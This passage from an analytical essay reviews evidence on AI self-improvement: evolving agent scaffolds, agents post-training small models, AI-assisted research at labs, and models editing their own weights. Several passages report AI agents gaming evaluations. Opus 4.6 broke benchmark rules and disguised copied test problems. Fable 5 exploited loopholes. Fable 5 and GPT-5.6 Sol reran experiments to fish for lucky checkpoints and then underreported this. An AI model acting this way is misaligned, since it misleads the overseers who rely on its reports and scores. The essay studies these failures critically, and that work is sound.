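These agents use self-specific knowledge. To change its editing tool, an agent must know how that particular tool works, which no textbook describes. It can learn this by opening the file, so it doesn't need the information before it starts. It also doesn't need privileged access to itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnosed the faults of an agent that ran on Claude, and in AIDE² an agent running on Claude rewrote agents that ran on Gemini. None of the systems inspected the weights of the model they used.

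Moving the improvements to a different model tests premise 2. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and replaced the model. The agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent, and 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 23.0%. Ren, Rong and colleagues also found that the program ELITE had developed with DeepSeek did better on a Qwen model than rival programs did.

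The Polyglot results are less encouraging. The best agent evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3%, barely above the starting agent's 32.0%, and the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was equally small. They count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but much of the original gain may have come from fitting the program to o3-mini's particular behaviour. That fit would also be a form of self-specific knowledge, which the loop would have acquired by keeping whatever scored well, without anyone having to describe the model's behaviour.

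Premise 3 therefore fails for scaffolds, because a model can find out how its own program works. Someone who accepts DragonGod's argument could reply that the program was always the easy part, and that an agent that changes only its program will soon reach the limits of its model.

### The ceiling set by fixed weights

Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that their system is "inherently limited" by the model it uses. The ELITE experiments suggest how much the model matters. On SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent solved 33.3% of tasks with Qwen-3.7-Plus, and the best of the three self-improving systems raised this to 50.0%. With DeepSeek, the same starting agent solved 60.0% without any self-improvement.

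Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when fixed weights guarantee that improvement will level off. Suppose V₀ is the initial quality of an agent's work on a scale from 0 to 1, and η₁, η₂ and so on are the gains from each round of revision. Since quality can't exceed 1,

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

The score cannot exceed 1, so the gains must shrink towards zero. An agent that started at 0.6 and gained 0.05 every round would reach the maximum after eight rounds. If a model with weights W can never score above some value V*(W), whatever scaffold it builds, the same reasoning applies with V*(W) as the maximum.

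The paper's central result, the "Stationarity Dichotomy", is that if the set of changes an agent can make stays fixed, each round must eventually bring less improvement than the one before. Improvement can keep up its pace only if the set grows, though growth doesn't guarantee this. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that an agent can enlarge the set without changing its weights. For example, it might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use the script in later rounds to check repairs that it couldn't check before. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where a sharper tool lets the same hands do more.

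On this view, fixed weights limit how capable an agent can become, but its abilities may not approach that limit slowly or steadily. They could rise quickly after a change to the agent's tools, even though nobody has retrained the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training and so could miss such a rise. They recommend that auditors also track changes to the scaffold.

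A system that simply picks the best answer from its agents can do no better than its best member, however many agents it has. A vote could do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. The researchers tested 30 agents, all using Claude models, on 55 programming tasks. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks, and on some tasks every agent failed.

The argument assumes that new scaffolds can enlarge the set of possible changes and that V*(W) exists. The paper states both assumptions openly but tests neither. Its data show gains levelling off, on a benchmark and in 401 real programming sessions with AI. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show the same pattern, so the levelling off may have nothing to do with fixed weights. The paper proposes, but does not run, an experiment that holds a model fixed while adding tools one at a time, and measures both the gain per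 round and the number of tasks the agent can solve given many attempts. The closest evidence it cites is a study by Xue and Yang, in which a model designed its own improvement process as it worked. A strong model did better this way than with processes designed by people, but a medium one did worse.

We also can't infer much from the ceiling about how capable an agent could become. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to level off even if the agent's abilities keep growing, and an open-ended goal may have no maximum. V*(W) may be far above what current scaffolds achieve. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised one model's score from 20% to 50%, and nobody knows how much further a better program could raise it.

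Fixed weights reliably limit an agent only if it has to keep using the same model. An agent that can write any program can write one that trains a neural network, so it could produce a successor with different weights and a higher limit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues name such training as a next step, but they left it out because of the computing it would require.

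## Agents that train language models

An agent would most plausibly produce a successor with different weights through ordinary machine-learning engineering. The agent collects data, writes a training script, runs it, tests the result and tries again. Researchers usually measure this skill by giving agents a small open model that the agents can run and alter any number of times.

### Post-training a small model in ten hours

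*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, one test to train it for, internet access and ten hours with a single high-end chip. A base model has been trained to predict text but hasn't been through post-training, so it may have learned an answer and still fail to give it in a usable form. The agents started without training code, data or settings. The rules barred them from training on the test questions or handing in a different model. A language model checked each run for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score. The benchmark paired each of four base models, which had 1.7 billion to 4 billion weights, with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations.

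In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short Python functions. Gemma solved none of the 20 problems Claude first tried it on. Claude found training data on the web and started training on 203,178 examples, but after almost six hours the training had timed out at 38%. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a shorter round of training. The test program then failed to load the new model because a configuration file was missing, so Claude downloaded the file. Gemma now solved 28.7% of the test problems, and one more round of training raised this to 37.3%. The whole run cost $4.62 in model fees. Claude learned what it needed about Gemma during the task, by running it and reading error messages.

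To combine the seven tests into one score, Rank and colleagues gave each test i a weight

wᵢ = 1/(official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ),

rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The official score belongs to the version that the model's developer post-trained. Tests on which official post-training adds little therefore count for more. The table gives average scores across the four models for the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The "better prompt" column shows the base models without any training, when the prompt contains worked examples and drops the chat format.

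| Test | Base model | Base model, better prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
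| Medical dialogue | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score, but a better prompt alone more than doubled it. The agent's entire lead over the better prompt came from function calling, in which a model turns a request into an exact command for another program. With the weights above, function calling contributes about 5.5 points to a lead of 5.1, so ten hours of training did slightly worse than the better prompt on the other six tests combined. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers is enough. They think reaching 50% will probably take reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model's answers, or new methods.

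In function calling, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to a score of 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent also trained SmolLM3 3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, even though the developer had post-trained that version for tool use. The agents trained the models for this one skill, whereas the official versions also have to chat, reason and write in several languages.

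The 89% also calls for caution because a public copy of the function-calling test labels its questions as training data, and the same OpenAI agent trained on them in other runs. The judge caught this with three of the four base models. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check, but Rank and colleagues warn that the judge can miss violations. Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. In one case, it renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot.

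All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training on worked examples, and spent their effort choosing data and adjusting settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second step. The Claude agents' scores still rose quickly from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% within about half a year of Sonnet's release.

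### Adding human experience

The agents made some mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) noticed that agents spoiled training data by packing examples together incorrectly or using the wrong chat format. They turned the way people handle such work into a set of tools and rules. The agent must try a small training run before a large one, test each model with the benchmark's own program, and read 15 randomly chosen answers. It must then classify the main failures as problems with the data, the training or the prompt format, and record what it will try next.

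On PostTrainBench, this raised the score of an agent running GPT-5.4 from 23.21 to 26.94, above Opus 4.6's 23.2. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 12.13 to 19.58. When Rank and colleagues ran a GPT-5.4 agent three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Luck could therefore explain part of the smaller gain, but it is less likely to explain the larger one.

Yu and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time, using GPT-5.4 to train Qwen3-4B. The complete system scored 32.6. It scored 29.1 without the rules for preparing data, 24.0 without the rules for testing, and 24.1 without the record of past attempts. Removing the training tools lowered the score most, to 20.2, which was below the 26.7 the agent had scored with no help. The added knowledge was all about training models in general and would be just as useful for a model the agent had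 never seen. This is evidence against premise 2, the claim that an improver needs knowledge specific to the system it improves. The rules told the agent to gather facts about the particular model, but it gathered them by running tests.

### Improvement over repeated rounds

PostTrainBench rewards an agent for raising one score, but a useful successor has to improve at many things, or at least not get worse at them. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents try to improve a model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science together, over five rounds. In each round, the agent picks data from a public library, a fixed procedure trains the model on it, and the agent sees the new scores and all of the model's answers. The agent then revises a written list of principles for choosing data. Separate tests that the agent never sees determine its final result.

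For each run, the researchers took the round that scored best on the visible tests and measured it on the hidden ones. Claude Code running Opus 5 improved its models by an average of 2.3 percentage points. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol improved its models by 0.6 points, while the models trained by an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash got worse by 0.3 points. Relative to the starting scores, Claude's gain was 9.2%, but subjects in which the model started very low heavily influence this figure.

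Claude's gain was also uneven, averaging about 5.3 points on Ministral 3 3B and 1.6 on Qwen3-4B, which implies roughly no gain on Olmo 3 7B. Ministral's score in medicine rose from 23.7% to 38.5%, while its score in mathematics fell from 38.9% to 34.6%. Qwen's mathematics score also fell.

In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the best round came before the last. An agent could keep the best version, but a process that peaks after a few rounds won't produce accelerating improvement. Agents that ran on the same language model again differed widely by scaffold, with average gains of between 0.2 and 4.3 points.

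### Faster training code

Agents have done better at making training faster, where a timer gives a quick and reliable score. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had improved the training of the Gemini models it runs on. AlphaEvolve uses these models to propose changes to a program, tests every version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which made that code 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do the kind of work that had taken engineers months.

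A 23% increase in speed saves roughly a fifth of the time a step takes, so the two figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of training time. Speeding up that code alone could therefore never have saved more than about 5%. Gemini did help speed up Gemini's training, but this depended on the code, the chips and a timer, and another model could have proposed the same change.

Newer models are better at such work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of those using Opus 4.6 in about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

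In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. Fable 5 set a record but also exploited loopholes in the rules. Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment on training a small model and cut off the agents' internet access, because earlier agents had seemed to fixate on published solutions. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method.

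### Inventing a training method

To test whether an agent can invent something new, researchers need an idea that is missing from its training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used SDPO, a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 finished training too early to know about it. Each had to develop a better training method, with 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, a strong existing method as a starting point and no internet access.

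Sol achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement, and its method slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded gains that didn't come from the method. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest ones, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

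Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they didn't have to invent the method. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but still fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several poor experiments. Epoch AI also gave the paper to Fable 5, which fell short too. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

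Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a broader task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate computing budget to write a paper on each question. The human authors graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

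The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors.

But the agents then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and settled for less interesting questions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Both agents had instructions to ask other AI systems for reviews, and those systems raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

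Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own solutions in mind and knew that an AI had written the submissions. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures. Agents already do well at steadily raising a known score, and Kirgis and colleagues say it is unclear what share of the work at leading AI companies is of that kind and what share needs open-ended research.

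### Research judgement and self-specific knowledge

Most of these failures look like poor research judgement. The agents gave up on promising ideas too early, trusted weak evidence and didn't act on criticism. Knowing facts about their own layers or weights would not have corrected any of this. The human authors couldn't observe the networks they studied from the inside either, and they wrote papers good enough to submit.

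PostTrainBench supports the same conclusion. The official models scored more than twice as high as the best agent's models. The people who developed the official models did not know what most of the weights did, so closing that gap does not require detailed knowledge of the weights. However, the developers used far more computing time than the agents had.

The agents' poor use of time and money comes closer to a lack of self-knowledge, because an agent that misjudges how fast it works will plan badly. Several agents on PostTrainBench stopped after two or three of their ten hours, and those that worked longer tended to score higher. But the agents could check the clock and their spending at any time, so they had the information and used it poorly. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second AI judged the exploration sufficient, and the agents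 still committed too soon.

A defender of premise 1, which requires an improver to know what to change, could point to ParetoRSI-Gym, where the agent saw every wrong answer and still chose data that made the models worse at mathematics. Knowing which weights supported that skill might have helped to protect it, as with the forgetting that evolution strategies caused. Better data might also have protected it, and the experiment can't show which would have helped.

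In nearly all of these tests, the agent trained a different model from the one it ran on. Even perfect knowledge of its own weights would not have helped, so the results show what agents can do with general skill but not how much self-knowledge would add. Qwen did write its own training data in the SEAL experiments, but a standard algorithm did the training. Some researchers have varied agents' general knowledge. Yu and colleagues gave them human engineering practice, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 a research paper. None of these studies gave some agents more information about themselves than others and compared the models they trained.

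### Evidence from AI companies

AI companies have their agents work on the companies' own models, which is closer to self-improvement. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol's instructions as fairly underspecified, and OpenAI said the work saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models doesn't mention this work. Luna is also a smaller relative of Sol, not a more capable successor.

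OpenAI also reported that the amount of text its models generate per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. This shows that researchers use the model more, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make progress.

Anthropic made stronger claims in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the company said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This is hard to reconcile with the poor decisions that Kirgis and colleagues saw in Opus 4.8. The two accounts may concern different kinds of work, since choosing the next step in an established project is easier than recognising that the project has failed.

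The most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

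The estimate rests mainly on a combined index of test scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

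METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Even if the 80% figure is right, it covers every way AI helps, from fixing crashed jobs to suggesting experiments, so we can't tell from it whether Claude's knowledge of Claude played any part.

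Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR and Anthropic also read some of the evidence differently. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed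 the company's early warning threshold.

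## Models that read and edit their own weights

When an agent trains a model, it chooses the data and settings, and a training algorithm computes each weight. In November 2026, several research groups tested a more direct method, in which a language model examines a network's weights and writes new values into them. One group had a small model repeatedly edit its own weights this way, which is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than the experiments described so far.

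### Weight-space programming

Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked it what each network did, how to repair it, or how to write a new one. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout in one reply, without running any code. The network scored 517, while one of the same design scored 25 after 500 million training steps. Other groups soon applied the method to networks for robotics and medical imaging, as described in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

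The experiment most relevant to self-improvement used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights. This model often repeats itself while reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra could analyse the weights and try its edits on 50 batches of practice problems, but it could not train the model. It traced the looping to one direction in the activations (a particular pattern of numbers) that two layers were adding. It then changed 131,072 weights to remove that pattern from the layers' output. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

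In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Before editing, 93.3% of Qwen's answers ran out of tokens and all the others were correct, so its accuracy was 6.7%. An edit could therefore raise accuracy substantially just by getting Qwen to finish its answers. With 50 batches, Claude raised accuracy to 58.1%, but used a different fix. It made the word "Wait" less likely, made the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, and multiplied the scores of all tokens by 0.68.

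The last change is almost the same as adjusting a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The chance of choosing token i is proportional to

e^(zᵢ/T),

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. Multiplying every score by s gives e^(szᵢ/T), which is the same as using a temperature of T/s. Kundu ran the model at a temperature of 0.6, so Claude's edit in effect raised it to 0.6/0.68 ≈ 0.88. This change alone brought accuracy to 20.9%, or 28% of the full gain, and a user could have had most of that by changing the setting.

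Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Claude's edit lowered Gemma's score from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The large gains on Qwen therefore seem to come from removing an obstacle to abilities Qwen already had.

Kundu also tested what Claude could learn from weights alone. In all 15 attempts across three small language models, Claude found a familiar mechanism, the attention heads that copy earlier text. But when asked what language each model had learned, it guessed "English" all 15 times, although one had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters.

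### A model that edits itself

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, let Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights. The process works as follows:

1. The model sees the names and sizes of 318 arrays of weights from all 24 of its layers. It also sees its recent practice results, with the correct answers and the ends of a few of its responses.
2. It picks one or two arrays and receives summary statistics, such as their averages, along with up to 64 of their values.
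3. It selects a block of weights and one of seven operations. It can set the block to zero, multiply it, add a number to it, fill it with a number, redraw it at random, remove a direction from it or apply a short formula.
4. An ordinary program applies the edit to a copy of the model and tests the copy on two batches of practice questions. It keeps the edit if the copy does no worse on either batch and gains enough correct answers in total.
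5. The edited model then answers the next questions and proposes the next edit.

The researchers ran two versions. The first listed the arrays in random order, used batches of 32 questions, and kept an edit if it gained at least one correct answer. The second listed the arrays in layer order, used batches of 128 questions, and required a gain of at least three correct answers. Some of the best models from the first version then continued under the second.

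The table gives test accuracy on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Ling and colleagues chose the best model from each method using separate questions. They also tested Astra's two published edits. The simple one sets 256 columns of an attention grid to zero, and the stronger one removes a direction.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.8 | 7.0 |
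| Self-editing, random order | 31.9 | 17.7 |
| Self-editing, layer order | 61.0 | 24.2 |
| Self-editing, continued | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Random search | 32.8 | 13.6 |
| Best single random edit | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Astra's simple edit | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Astra's stronger edit | 66.9 | 49.5 |

The self-editing figures are from the best of 12 or more runs. To measure typical performance, the researchers picked six runs of the layer-order version in advance for each test. These runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

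### Understanding or selection

The edit that produced the 61.0% model shows how little understanding the process needed. Qwen read that the average of one array was −1.979. It multiplied 16 numbers in a different array by that average and added it to all 16 numbers in the first array. Qwen said it was undoing a mistaken multiplication of the weights by this number, but that would have required dividing. Even so, the number of correct answers in the two practice batches rose from 12 and 20 to 78 and 87.

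The 16 numbers Qwen changed are logarithms of the rates at which parts of the first layer lose information about earlier text. Adding −1.979 to each logarithm multiplies the rate by e^(−1.979) ≈ 0.14, so these parts now lose that information about one-seventh as fast. This is a plausible change to make in a model that loops, but it was missing from Qwen's explanation.

Qwen's other proposals were no more insightful. Of the 11,580 it made, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole array, which the instructions forbade. The program kept only 12% of the valid ones. When the list was in layer order, 62% of valid edits changed the first layer on it, but only 2.9% changed that layer when the order was random. One explanation consisted entirely of "The cost of one chair is $11", which Qwen had copied from the end of a practice answer.

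Random search chose its edits at random but used the same tests to decide which to keep. On GSM8K, it did as well as the random-order version of self-editing. On MATH-500, it found no improvement with the same number of trials, and reached 13.6% only with about 70% more trials. Qwen's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance on the harder test. Ling and colleagues did not run random search in layer order, so it is unclear how much of the jump to 61.0% could have come from random changes to the first layer. They also didn't compare self-editing with evolution strategies, which combine the scores of many random changes instead of keeping or rejecting one edit at a time.

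Qwen also showed no sign of becoming better at improving itself. In a control experiment, the original model proposed every edit and only the copy that answered questions changed. This worked about as well on average. Longer runs also tended to stall. Of the three GSM8K runs the researchers picked in advance, the best reached 53.3% after four more rounds and fell to 51.6% after eight.

The results also provide no evidence that a model edits itself better than another model would. Astra's stronger edit beat every self-edited model, and Claude's 50-batch edit reached 68.2% on GSM8K. This isn't a fair test of self-knowledge, because Astra and Claude are much more capable than Qwen and could analyse the weights with their own code. Claude could also change the output layer, which Qwen was not allowed to do. A fairer test would have a different small model edit Qwen under the same rules. But the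 results so far suggest that general skill and good tools matter more than any advantage a model has in editing itself, which counts against premise 2.

### Self-editing by a larger model

A more capable model edited itself more deliberately. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3.5 models, with 2 billion to 27 billion weights, Python access to their own weights. Each model could run itself up to 20 times on batches of practice problems or texts, read its activations, and compare its edited and original versions on the same questions. The software blocked any form of training.

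The largest model noticed that nearly all of its finished answers were correct but that many ran out of tokens. It compared its activations during finished and unfinished answers, calculated the direction u from one average to the other, and weakened that direction in two grids of weights in layer 8:

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW.

Here uuᵀW is the part of the grid W whose output lies along u, so the edit reduces this part by 5%. On 490 new problems, with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

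Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions in which the software checked an edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted nothing in five sessions. In the other three, its edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and the two larger gains were statistically significant. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another, and the best one came last by chance. The results therefore don't show improvements accumulating, although the researchers present the sessions as a model that "only gets better".

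That edit added 0.5 to one set of values in each of 48 layers. According to the model, this makes the layers forget faster, whereas the small Qwen model improved after its first layer began to forget more slowly. The models and layers differ, but many kinds of disturbance may be able to break a loop. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so much of this gain also seems to come from finishing more answers.

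The smaller models failed with the same tools. The 2-billion-weight model called itself "a text model without actual neural network weights" and changed nothing. The next two added random noise to their weights. One withdrew its edits after its tests showed they had ruined the model, while the other submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the larger model was better at running experiments and acting on the results. Other agents lacked this general research skill when they trained models, and it would be just as useful for editing a different network. The researchers completed only one self-editing session at each smaller size and did not compare the largest model's edits with random edits that had passed the same checks.

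### Finding a fault and choosing an edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that a fact's identified location in a model gave almost no guidance about where an edit would successfully change it. Earlier researchers had located facts by disrupting a model's processing, then restoring the activations in one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the correct answer. Those layers were not reliably the best ones to edit, and an edit could succeed in a layer where the method had not located the fact. One possible reason is that information passes through many layers, so a change in one can override what another contributes.

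The 27-billion-weight model ran into the same problem. Its activations for finished and unfinished answers differed most in the late layers, so it edited those first, and most of its tests showed that these edits did harm. It submitted an edit to layer 8, where the difference was much smaller. In a later session, however, an edit to a late layer, layer 63, raised accuracy by 4.0 points. The best edit applied the same change to all 48 layers of one type, so it didn't depend on finding a particular location.

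Researchers and models have also found several places to fix looping in small Qwen models. Astra changed layers 15 and 19, Claude changed the output, and Qwen's own best edits changed its first layer. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes a fix that gradient descent found in the first three layers. This fix adds almost the same numbers whatever the input, in directions nearly unrelated to the one Astra removed. An accurate account of one mechanism would therefore not have revealed the best edit, or even that there were several good ones.

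Knowledge of the activations did help Astra, however. Its stronger edit removed a direction it had calculated from them and scored 66.9% on GSM8K, compared with 22.0% for its simple edit and 22.3% for the best single random edit. This is the clearest case here in which studying a network's internals produced a much better edit. Claude did slightly better with changes to the output, though, so the result doesn't show that such study was necessary.

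Locating the problem was far more useful when there was only one. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of a grid in layer 30 of the 27-billion-weight model with random numbers, and the damaged copy could not solve any of 200 test problems. They asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt. The model compared the largest weight in each grid it checked with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged grid and at most 163 in the others. The model limited extreme values in the damaged grid and, because it overestimated the extent of the damage, in 19 others.

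| Version | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Damaged copy | 0.0 |
| Changes to the other 19 grids only | 0.5 |
| The model's full repair | 33.0 |
| Change to the damaged grid only | 55.0 |
| Undamaged model | 58.5 |

The model had found the right grid, but its error about the others led to a 22-point loss. It had tested its repair only on text, yet the repair also raised the copy's accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%. The undamaged model scored 84.3%. This is strong evidence that a model can find and fix a fault in a copy of its own network. But the fault was artificial and showed up in a simple statistic. An unwanted behavior learned in training may involve many weights, none of which looks unusual.

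### Improvement by many small edits

Such edits might become a fast route to self-improvement if models could understand their networks much better. Lermen expects an AI that understands its own workings to improve extremely quickly, which would make interpretability research risky. In the discussion of his essay, one reader argued that AI is better at simple, repetitive work than at major conceptual breakthroughs, and that interpretability could turn self-improvement into such work, with an AI examining millions of small mechanisms in its own network and adjusting each one. Another reader thought a high-quality interpretability system that AIs could use on themselves was among the most likely immediate causes of a catastrophe.

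The main reply, mentioned earlier, is that direct editing has so far brought poor returns. The new results weaken that reply somewhat, since Astra and Claude achieved large gains by changing a tiny share of the weights. But these gains came from a model with an unusually simple fault, which training can also fix with little compute. The gradient descent in *A Bias in Disguise* took nine minutes on one chip, used 7,111 of the model's own answers and changed 4,096 weights. Astra's edit also rarely stopped the loops when the researchers limited answers to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens.

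Training can also add skills that a model largely lacks. On PostTrainBench, the best agent taught small models function calling, which better prompts had barely improved. None of the edits to language models described here achieved anything similar.

The gains from millions of small edits would also have to accumulate. In *A Bias in Disguise*, combining Astra's edit with a 1,398-weight version of the trained edit raised one score from 41.0% to 43.8% but lowered another from 44.8% to 40.4%. The long self-editing runs also tended to stall, although the editor in those runs was a weak model.

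Testing each small edit would be expensive too. Suppose an edit raises accuracy from 50% to 50.1%. To measure accuracy with a typical error of 0.05 percentage points, the system would need

n = 0.5 × 0.5/0.0005² = 1,000,000

answers. Testing both versions on the same questions would reduce this number, but not enough to make millions of separate tests cheap. An interpretability tool would change the calculation if it could predict an edit's effect reliably enough to make most tests unnecessary. The same tool could help people too, and Barez and colleagues count editing a model's knowledge among the ways in which interpretability could make AI safer.

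Gradient descent already makes many small changes at once, so edits based on understanding would add most where it fails, as with Yudkowsky's changes that help only in combination. One of Kundu's experiments comes close to this. Training had produced a network that never got a simulated car to the top of a hill. Claude changed about 1.5% of the network's weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded every time. But the network had only 4,547 weights, and Claude installed a standard textbook strategy, pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving, rather than correcting what the network had learned.

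## Keeping goals unchanged through self-modification

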